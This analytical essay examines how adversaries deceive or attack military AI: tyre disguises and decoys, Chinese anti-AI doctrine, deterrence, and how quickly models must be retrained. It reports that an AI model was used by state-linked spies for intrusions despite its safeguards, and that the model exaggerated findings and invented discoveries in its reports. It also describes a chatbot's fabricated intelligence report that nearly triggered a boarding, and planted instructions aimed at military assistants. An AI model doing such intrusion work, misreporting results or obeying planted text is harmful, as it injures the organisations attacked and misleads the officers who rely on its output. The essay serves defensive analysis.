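Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked Engels, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of Russian bombers there. Some observers thought the tyres were makeshift armour against small drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia meant them to confuse missiles that recognise a target by its appearance.

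The British Storm Shadow missile and its French twin carry an infrared camera and compare its images with stored pictures of the target, so jamming radio signals does not affect them. Ukraine had recently received both, and reportedly had a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile that worked the same way. A layer of tyres could change both the outline of an aircraft's wing and its heat pattern.

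The War Zone treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation that tyres are placed on aircraft to confuse image-matching missiles. Moore said that once tyres are on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In the passages quoted, she was talking about computer vision models in general and did not mention missiles. A missile that matches stored images need not use a neural network, so it may not be affected by a trick that works on an image-analysis program.

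Moore didn't give any figures either. An earlier article, The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, called the tactic's effectiveness unknown, and nobody seems to have published a measurement since. Outsiders have therefore only inferred that the tyres were meant to affect missiles, and the claim that they affect computer vision rests on one official's statement.

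Evidence from combat also leaves open whether tyres placed on an aircraft can fool image-recognition software. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled deep into Russia in lorries. Its footage showed tyres on the wings of some of the bombers. But people steered the drones by video for much of the attack, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

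If the tyres do work against AI, Russia could have chosen them without seeing the model's weights. It only had to know that its enemy looked for aircraft by their shape, and guess that few training pictures showed aircraft covered in tyres. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box relied on much the same reasoning.

Moore was making a point about speed. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and have a model retrained on them, because an army that takes six months to deal with tyres may find that the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each new disguise fools the model completely until the owner fields an update, and earlier updates don't help against later disguises. If the enemy changes its disguise every $a$ days and the owner needs $r$ days to respond, the enemy fools the model for this share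 of the time:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{r}{a}\right)$$

If an adversary changes its disguise every 30 days, an owner who takes six months to adapt to each disguise will never catch up, and one who takes ten days will still be unable to detect the adversary for a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that an armed force would need days to weeks to develop a fix, then hours to send out new software, or weeks if it had to retrain people. They don't estimate how long it would take to notice the problem, which would depend on luck, spot checks and statistical warnings. This could easily be the longest part of $r$. An image analyst might spot tyres in a satellite picture the same day, but a missile that misses leaves little evidence of what its camera saw.

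Ruzic argues that Russia adapts particularly fast. He writes that its engineers can observe a new Western system and field a countermeasure within weeks, while Western defence programmes usually take five to ten years from concept to deployment. The comparison is a little unfair, since designing a new aircraft takes longer than modifying an existing one. He also notes that German contractors now send software updates straight to Ukraine based on combat reports, so Western suppliers can also move quickly in wartime.

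### Decoys in Ukraine

A decoy, unlike a disguise, can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. Russia painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac next to real ones at Engels, and made at least one fake submarine at a naval base. According to The War Zone, Russia probably meant them to lure weapons with imaging seekers away from real targets. It reports no weapon that struck one, so, as with the tyres, the evidence doesn't show whether they worked.

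Ukraine has used decoys more widely. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The figure came from the side that built the decoys, but it is evidence of an effect and not just an intention. The decoys apparently fooled people watching video from reconnaissance drones, so the episode provides little evidence about AI.

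Decoys may be able to fool the software in newer Russian systems directly. Ruzic describes the Z-16E, a reconnaissance drone that can automatically detect, identify and track targets for the export version of the Lancet. A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, so a cheaper decoy that attracts one pays for itself even before counting the real vehicle it protects. No public figures show how often such software mistakes decoys for real targets.

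The attacker may not be able to tell from its own statistics that decoys are fooling its weapons. By mid-2024, Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancet drones hit their targets. But if operators record strikes on convincing plywood decoys as successes, the decoys raise the hit rate. An army that retrained its model on such records would also teach it that the decoys were genuine targets, so the enemy would in effect have poisoned the training data.

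Better analysis should make simple decoys less useful. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable fighter would not be enough, because advanced algorithms would discount it. In his view, a decoy also has to imitate the signals a real aircraft gives off and the daily activity around it. A program that monitors a site for weeks might detect that an aircraft never moves and that no fuel truck visits it. Having to fake all of this would make deception more expensive, but an enemy who knew which signs the program relied on could save money by faking only those.

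### A company's model in the service of spies

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its Claude model for espionage, and said it had high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. This is the best-documented recent case of an adversary turning an AI system to its own purposes, and it involved no captured equipment or knowledge of the model's weights.

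Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. The group behind the intrusions used the model through accounts, as any customer would, and got it to do work that its safeguards should have prevented. The group needed to know only how the model responded to requests. The intrusions were real, but the measurements are Anthropic's own, and some security specialists complained that it published too little technical detail for others to check.

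According to Anthropic, the model's reports sometimes exaggerated its findings, included passwords that did not work, or described public information as a secret discovery. The spies had to check its results, which slowed them down.

This comes close to the second half of Knight's claim, but the victims did not own the model. Anthropic kept control of its computers throughout. It noticed the activity in September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. It could do this because every request passed through its systems. If the group had downloaded an openly released model and run it on its own machines, nobody could have cut off its access.

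An army would be in greater danger if an enemy reached a model that already had authority to act inside the army's networks. The spies in this case had to find a way into each target from outside, but an enemy could avoid that step by planting instructions in text that a military assistant reads. The tests on web agents suggest that such an attack is possible, but there is no public case of one against an armed force.

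### The report about the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an AI chatbot had helped produce it.

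The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts CNN's reporting that an analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepted signals with public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

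Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the intelligence and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command that supplied the underlying intelligence answered CNN's questions. According to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. Homeland Security News Wire later wrote that analysts had believed the parts were on their way to Iran, a detail that is not in NDTV's summary of the CNN story.

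Nothing in these accounts suggests that an enemy was involved. CNN's sources described a chatbot that made something up, and one said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Yet the result would have suited an enemy who wanted to provoke a clash between the United States and China. The chatbot was working partly from a manifest that outsiders had written. If someone had planted misleading text in it, the officers who received the report would have seen the same confident warning in the usual format.

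To tell the two apart, investigators would need the original documents and a record of what the analyst asked and what the chatbot answered. They could look for planted text, then run the query again with the suspicious parts removed. If the false conclusion disappeared, that would point to tampering. Because chatbots can give different answers to the same question, investigators would have to repeat the test many times. CNN could not even establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

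Ordinary errors also make attacks harder to detect. Suppose AI helps to write 10,000 intelligence reports in a year, and 1% of them are seriously wrong by accident. If an enemy causes five more false reports, the total is 105. An investigator who assumed every false report was an accident would be right more than 95% of the time but would miss every attack.

The same check can stop both kinds of false report. The officials who halted the boarding needed to know only that the evidence did not support the chatbot's conclusion, not why the chatbot was wrong. But they checked when aircraft were already in the air, and some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressing analysts to produce reports faster. An enemy could benefit from knowing that analysts were short of time, even without knowing which model they used.

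### What stays secret

An adversary that finds a weakness in an enemy's AI has a strong reason to hide it. Britain and Germany each kept radar chaff secret for more than a year because using it would reveal it to the other side, and the public learned the details only after the war. An AI weakness could stop being useful even sooner after it is revealed if the owner can fix it with a software update. A country might save it for the first days of a major war, or use it so rarely that each failure looks like an accident.

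Owners also have reasons to stay silent. An army that admitted its targeting software had attacked decoys would tell the enemy which decoys to build more of. The army may also not know that its software was fooled, because wreckage rarely shows why a missile missed. An attacker whose patch or decoy failed has little reason to say so, and if the software recognised the tank anyway, the software's owner may never learn that anyone tried to fool it. Public cases therefore leave out many successful attacks and probably even more failed ones, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

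Those who do speak often benefit from what they say. Ukraine gains from announcing that Russia has wasted missiles on plywood decoys, AI companies gain political support when they accuse Chinese rivals of copying, and officials who want faster retraining can cite the tyres. Their accounts may still be true, but few come with evidence that an outsider could test.

There is no confirmed case of an enemy using knowledge of a model to defeat a military AI system, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. If there had been five such successes, each with a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.9^5$, or 59%. With 50 successes, it would be about 0.5%. On those assumptions, a handful of successes could easily have gone unnoticed, though frequent success would be hard to hide.

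## Military plans that depend on AI superiority

Armed forces are making AI central to their plans without knowing how often an enemy has already fooled it. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, set out the Pentagon's current AI strategy in a memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race that the fastest side will win, and orders the whole force to become "AI-first".

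His seven priority projects indicate what the department expects. Agent Network will develop AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff, including those who handle secret material, access to leading commercial models.

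The department also wants each new commercial model in service within 30 days of its public release, and will make this a main criterion for buying models. To keep up that pace, Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" he wants removed, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the officials who run weapons programmes, Courtney points out that the department must follow both the 30-day rule and the requirements Congress set in the 2026 defence act.

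The memorandum does not discuss how an enemy might attack American AI, though it mentions a classified annex. Hegseth wants to update systems "faster than the enemy can adapt", which would help against an enemy who has studied an older version. He also writes that commercial models are becoming more robust every day. Image models have improved on laboratory tests, but in the research on language models, larger ones were not consistently harder to attack.

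NATO expects much the same from AI. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sums up these expectations as speed, scale and autonomy. AI should shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, process far more sensor data than people can, and let large numbers of drones operate with little supervision. NATO also plans to combine data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks into one real-time picture of the battle. If that works, every headquarters will see a threat at once, but a successful deception will also reach all of them.

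NATO has paid more public attention to attacks on AI than Hegseth did in his memorandum. Its chief scientist's office funded Kunertova's study of how enemies might counter the alliance's AI. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, has published an AI handbook that warns commanders about biased data, opaque algorithms and people's tendency to trust machines too much, and recommends human oversight and rigorous validation.

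### Chinese plans to fight AI

Chinese military writers have similar expectations. In February 2020, an article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, argued that victory in "intelligentized" warfare would depend on an advantage in data, computing power and algorithms. It said that older warfare kept people in the loop but the new kind would have data in the loop, so the two sides would compete first for control of data.

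Another PLA Daily article, published that May, noted that breaking into and sabotaging an enemy's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on large amounts of data were still fragile when fed poisoned data. The writer expected states to field AI systems anyway, because no great power would dare to fall behind, and called this a prisoner's dilemma. Both articles appeared on the newspaper's forum page, so they are evidence of what Chinese military writers were debating, not of official doctrine.

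By May 2025, PLA Daily was arguing that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack the same three assets (data, algorithms and computing power) at once, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. The last column of this table is an inference from the experiments described earlier, not part of the Chinese plan.

| Target | Proposed methods | What the attacker would need to know |
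|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk or poisoned data; coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another | What the enemy's sensors look for and, for poisoning, where its training data comes from |
| Algorithms | Crafted inputs, logic tricks, interference with the signals that reward a program for doing well | How the model reaches its decisions |
| Computing power | Physical and cyber attacks on data centres and links; electromagnetic noise that keeps computers busy | Where the computers are and how data reaches them |

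Only the attacks on algorithms depend mainly on the kind of knowledge Knight had in mind. An attacker still has good reason to combine all three kinds of attack, because the owner needs clean data and working computers to retrain a fooled model.

A PLA Daily article from May 2025 urged the PLA to develop "anti-AI warfare", on the grounds that adversaries such as the United States would rely heavily on AI. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) reviewed it with six other PLA Daily articles on data from that month in *PLA Watch #5*, an Asia Society newsletter.

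### The exercise at Zhurihe

Defense One's main example of these ideas in practice is a night exercise at Zhurihe, a desert training ground. The Blue Force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as Red's artillery, and smoke rose from one battery after another. When Blue's guns began to move, as artillery usually does before the enemy can fire back, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units.

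Red's commander said he had spread decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. When Blue fired at them, it revealed the positions of its own guns.

The wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine led Russia to waste missiles. The decoys at Zhurihe also helped Red destroy the weapons aimed at them, which comes close to turning a system against its owner. Red only had to know what Blue was looking for, and nothing in the account suggests that it had access to Blue's software.

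It is unclear how much of this the AI caused, since the decoys may have convinced Blue's officers just as much. Defense One doesn't give the date of the exercise or the number of decoys. Controllers decided which guns counted as destroyed. Both forces belonged to the same army, so Red probably knew Blue's equipment much better than it would know an American unit's.

### Ambition and ability

Chinese companies already sell some of what the plan requires. Defense One lists camouflage that works against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras, inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and devices that create false radar targets. Tencent, whose laboratory tested the Tesla, runs a programme that attacks large AI models to find their weaknesses. Product catalogues do not show whether any of this works against American software. According to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media in English,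 a People's Daily article on 1 January 2026 described AI-driven electronic warfare as moving from theory to active deployment, but People's Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in making the army look advanced.

The PLA also trains to resist these tricks. According to Defense One, a Chinese drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in an August 2023 exercise to make its pilots tell them apart. The public evidence of Chinese ability is therefore strongest for decoys and camouflage, which require the least knowledge of a model. No public evidence shows that the PLA has poisoned a foreign army's training data or defeated its AI with a calculated attack.

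Chinese writers are frank about their army's problems with AI. Morris and colleagues found complaints about incompatible hardware and software, units that don't share data, and commanders who rely too heavily on automated systems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats integration as the key to the PLA's AI goals.

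The PLA may also depend on AI for reasons that make it easier to deceive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied PLA procurement requests in *China's Military AI Wish List* and found that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China uses AI and computer war games as a substitute for combat experience. Inexperienced officers would benefit most from good advice but would also be the least likely to notice when the advice was wrong.

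### Disagreement over the danger

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry an army that relies on AI. Knight and Marcus Comiter, who wrote the Belfer Center's study, argue that the weakness lies in the technology itself. If models go wrong because of how they learn, an army cannot solve the problem by buying a more capable model of the same kind, and each new use of AI gives the enemy another target. Neither tested a military system. The Go programs support their argument, because their superhuman skill did not protect them. But the best image models now withstand most small changes to a picture, so the severity of the weakness varies with the model and the attack.

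Zhang and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from their experiments at RAND. They argue that many attacks meant to hide objects would fail in practice because the attacker would need to know too much and would have no workable way to deliver the attack. Their outdoor trial supports the point about delivery. The point about knowledge is weaker, because in their own laboratory test an attacker with no inside knowledge did most of the damage that a fully informed attacker did. Their conclusion also does not cover decoys, poisoning or language models.

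Kunertova argues that military AI has no vulnerabilities that are new in kind compared with existing cyber risks, although an attack would matter more once commanders depend on the system. Her study combined published sources, interviews with experts, a closed workshop in Washington and a set of imagined futures. She tested no attacks. The experts thought that the likeliest moves against NATO's AI were:

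- blinding the sensors on reconnaissance aircraft and drones;
- spreading misinformation to confuse the software with data that fits no pattern;
- cutting undersea cables;
- spying on suppliers' laboratories.

An enemy could blind a sensor or cut a cable with little or no knowledge of the model. The experts also judged people to be the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, because people fall for phishing emails, reason with biases and lose skills they hand over to machines.

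The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, by contrast, describes AI-enabled systems as open to cyber attacks in ways that traditional military equipment is not. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Theft, jamming and camouflage are old, but repairing a model is different because it has no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct, and a retrained version may make many of the same mistakes.

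RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026, examines how attacks on AI could affect relations between states. The British foreign ministry commissioned the peer-reviewed study from RAND Europe, whose researchers analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. They conclude that such attacks may favour the side on the offensive, make a country's defences less credible, and be hard to tell from ordinary malfunctions. Scenarios can show how events might unfold, but they do not measure how often an attack would succeed.

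Whether AI favours the attacker is the most important of these questions for an army that plans to stay ahead. The European Leadership Network argues that attacking an AI system often takes less skill and money than building one, and that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance. But whether the enemy can break each version faster and more cheaply than the owner can repair it matters more than the cost of building, because the owner would have paid most of that cost even without an enemy. In Go, the defender needed little computation to learn to beat a known attack, but the attackers still won when they trained after the defender.

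### Deterrence and the risk of escalation

Deterrence depends on what an enemy believes about a country's weapons. RAND Europe finds that even a perceived vulnerability in British AI could weaken the credibility of Britain's defence among adversaries and allies. RAND argued in an earlier paper on nuclear risk that an AI capability can affect deterrence whether or not it exists. An enemy that wrongly believed it could blind British targeting software might start a war it would lose.

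False confidence in AI can be just as dangerous. In one future Kunertova imagines, AI gives armies no decisive advantage, but governments believe it does. Afraid of falling behind, they rush autonomous weapons forward before safety checks are finished and mistake routine exercises for preparations to strike at machine speed.

Participants in her workshop also considered how NATO might respond to a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven responses by how likely each was to escalate the conflict. They mostly turned first to diplomacy and electronic warfare, often together, and then to conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded sanctions as too slow for an immediate response. They thought the least likely and most escalatory response was a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with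 an electromagnetic pulse, and they agreed that NATO could not accept its use over its own territory.

The workshop concluded that how far a conflict escalates depends on the choice of target, the damage and the casualties, not on the use of AI. The PLA Daily article of May 2020, however, argued that AI speeds up decisions in war, which leaves the other side less time to react and makes striking first much more tempting. Kunertova partly agrees, since she thinks the speed and opacity of AI make accidental escalation more likely.

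Accidental escalation could start with a malfunction that leaders mistake for an attack. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a warning system fails by accident on 2% of days and that an enemy attack would always make it fail. If leaders put the chance of an attack on a given day at $q$, then after a failure they should put the chance that it was an attack at

$$\frac{q}{q + 0.02(1-q)}$$

In quiet times, with $q$ at 1%, the answer is 34%. In a crisis, with $q$ at 20%, it is 93%. The system fails in the same way in both cases, but in the crisis the leaders have good reason to believe they are under attack. If their fear of an attack was exaggerated to begin with, the failure will seem to confirm it.

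An owner can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an attack as a malfunction, which leaves the weakness in place. RAND Europe therefore recommends reviews after each serious incident, clear red lines, and ways to communicate with adversaries in a crisis. It also warns about networks that carry both conventional and nuclear orders. An enemy who meant to disrupt only conventional forces could damage the nuclear side by accident, and the owner might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

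### Where secrecy and testing conflict

Secrecy is the most obvious defence against an enemy who exploits knowledge of an algorithm. Kunertova recommends that NATO "deter by ambiguity" by hiding the design of its sensitive AI systems, so that enemies cannot work out how much they would really lose by attacking. She adds that NATO must still be able to tell interference from an ordinary fault, which requires its own engineers to understand the systems it hides from everyone else.

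Secrecy makes an AI system harder to test. Many published defences looked strong until outsiders who knew the design and had the weights attacked them. If an army doesn't let testers see inside its system, a good result may therefore mean little. But each outside team that receives the weights is another target for spies. If every organisation with a copy had an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak would be 2% with one organisation and about 18% with ten. For this reason, Kunertova suggests limiting how many people can access a model's parameters.

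Deciding what to do with the results is just as difficult. Publishing a list of weaknesses reveals them to the enemy, but keeping the list from allies leaves those allies exposed if they use the same model. RAND Europe wants governments to share more information with allies about incidents and new techniques. An enemy also has little reason to believe a government that claims its AI is resilient but publishes no evidence.

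Kerckhoffs's principle suggests keeping the weights secret but testing the system as if the enemy had them. If the system does well, a leak will matter less, and even if it does badly, the owner learns how much depends on the secret. The teams in DARPA's SABER exercises attack with different amounts of information, so they could measure that dependence directly.

The Pentagon's own rules limit how much it can keep secret. Anyone can study a commercial model from the day it goes on sale. Hegseth also wants outside companies to be able to replace parts of a system without the main contractor's help, which means giving those companies documentation of how the parts connect. This would make a compromised model easier to replace, but more people would know how the system works.

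Defense One recommends rigorous and repeated testing by teams that imitate the enemy. Hegseth's memorandum treats testing as a possible obstacle, though it also calls for continuous experiments in the field. Soldiers who use a system every day will find many of its ordinary faults, but they are less likely to find out what an enemy could do to it unless someone in the exercise is trying to fool it. Defense One therefore also recommends that the opposing forces in American exercises have decoys and AI of their own.

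China has a similar shortage of realistic tests. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, a Chinese review of AI in critical infrastructure, that the country lacks an overall plan for making AI resilient and that its evaluations do not include real-world conditions. They call for realistic tests that others can repeat.

### Using several different models

An army could use several models so that an attack on one would not disable them all, but an attack that works on one model often works on others, as the attack on KataGo did on FineArt. Language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text.

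Systems that work in different ways offer better protection than two similar neural networks. Kunertova recommends varied early warning systems, such as passive radar, which only listens for signals, combined with other sensors. But each extra system needs its own testing, maintenance and trained staff, and the owner has to decide in advance what to do when the systems give conflicting results.

### Replacing models faster than an enemy can break them

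Hegseth's demand for constant updates assumes that a model can change before the enemy has learned to defeat it. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what this would take. Suppose an enemy needs $b$ days to break each new version of a model, and the owner then needs $r$ days to notice and replace it. The model is sound for $b$ days out of every $b + r$, so the share of time for which it is sound is

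$$\frac{b}{b + r}$$

If the enemy needs 30 days and the owner needs 10, the model is sound 75% of the time. The table varies both numbers.

| Days the enemy needs to break a version | Owner needs 3 days | Owner needs 10 days | Owner needs 30 days | Owner needs 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 30 | 91% | 75% | 50% | 14% |
| 90 | 97% | 90% | 75% | 33% |

The share depends only on the ratio of the two times. If the model takes 30 days to break and the owner takes 10 days to respond, the owner can raise the share from 75% to 86% either by making the model take twice as long to break or by responding twice as fast. If the times vary from one version to the next, the formula still gives the long-run share when $b$ and $r$ are averages.

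This explains why owners are tempted to skip tests. If skipping some of them cut the owner's response from 10 days to 5, and the new versions were no easier to break, the model would be sound 86% of the time. But if the enemy could break the less-tested versions in 15 days instead of 30, the model would be sound 75% of the time, the same as with full testing.

The Pentagon's 30-day rule also gives an enemy a head start. Suppose the enemy starts work on a commercial model the day it is released publicly, and the army fields a nearly identical version 20 days later. The enemy then needs only 10 more days to complete its 30 days of work, so if the army takes 10 days to respond, the model is sound half the time. If the army takes the full 30 days to field the model, the enemy has finished by the time it enters service. Hegseth's insistence on speed makes sense here, though training the military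 version further so that it differs from the public one might also help.

The calculation assumes that every new version forces the enemy to start again. But in RAND's laboratory test, attacks built on one network worked almost as well on another with the same design and training data. If the enemy could adapt an old attack in 5 days, a model with a 10-day response would be sound only a third of the time. Real attacks also succeed only some of the time, and a new version can introduce new faults.

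The enemy may also wait before attacking. An owner usually notices a weakness only after somebody uses it, so the 10 days needed to replace the model start at the first attack, not at the enemy's discovery. If the enemy breaks a version on day 30 but waits until day 200 to attack, the owner replaces the model on day 210, and it has been sound for 14% of that time. The enemy also chose when the last 10 days would fall, perhaps to coincide with an invasion. A model that is sound on 75% of days will therefore not necessarily work in 75% of battles.

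An owner can partly overcome this by replacing models on a schedule, before problems appear. If an enemy needs 30 days to defeat a model and has no head start, a new version every 20 days would replace each model in time, provided each version was really new to the enemy. Nobody has shown that an army can make a version different enough, test it properly and install it on every drone at that pace.

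### Fallbacks and human judgement

Because replacement will sometimes come too late, an army also needs a way to fight without the AI. Kunertova recommends that NATO keep secondary systems that can transmit information when the main ones fail, and that troops rehearse with them. She advises against simply making a digital copy of every existing procedure. A backup that runs on the same model, or depends on the same sensors and cables, could fail for the same reason as the main system.

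Average performance can understate the value of such a fallback. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a headquarters can assess 100 possible targets a day with AI, 20 without it if the staff practise regularly, and 5 if they don't. If the AI works 75% of the time, the headquarters averages 80 targets a day with practice and about 76 without, a difference that may seem too small to justify the training time. But on a day when the AI fails, practised staff assess four times as many targets as unpractised staff.

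Human judgement is the other common safeguard. In China, Lieutenant General He Lei argued in 2024 that decisions about life and death must stay with people. Defense One reports that PLA writers want war games to include deceptions so that commanders learn when to overrule a machine. American policy also keeps people in charge of autonomous weapons. But people need time and independent information to check a machine effectively, as the KataGo games showed. At Zhurihe, an officer who saw only the targeting software's output would have had no reason to stop the firing.

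Checking the AI's output against another source slows decisions, and the main reason for buying the software is to speed them up. If AI picks out a target in 10 seconds and a person needs 5 minutes to confirm it, most of the gain in speed is lost. Commanders could reserve the slower check for decisions that would expose their own forces or start a wider conflict, and let the software act alone on tasks where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, such as pointing a camera.

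A commander can also trust an AI system too little, especially after an enemy has deliberately caused a few obvious failures. The war games that PLA writers propose would let instructors see when and why officers override an algorithm that is wrong. They would be more useful if instructors also counted how often officers override one that is right.
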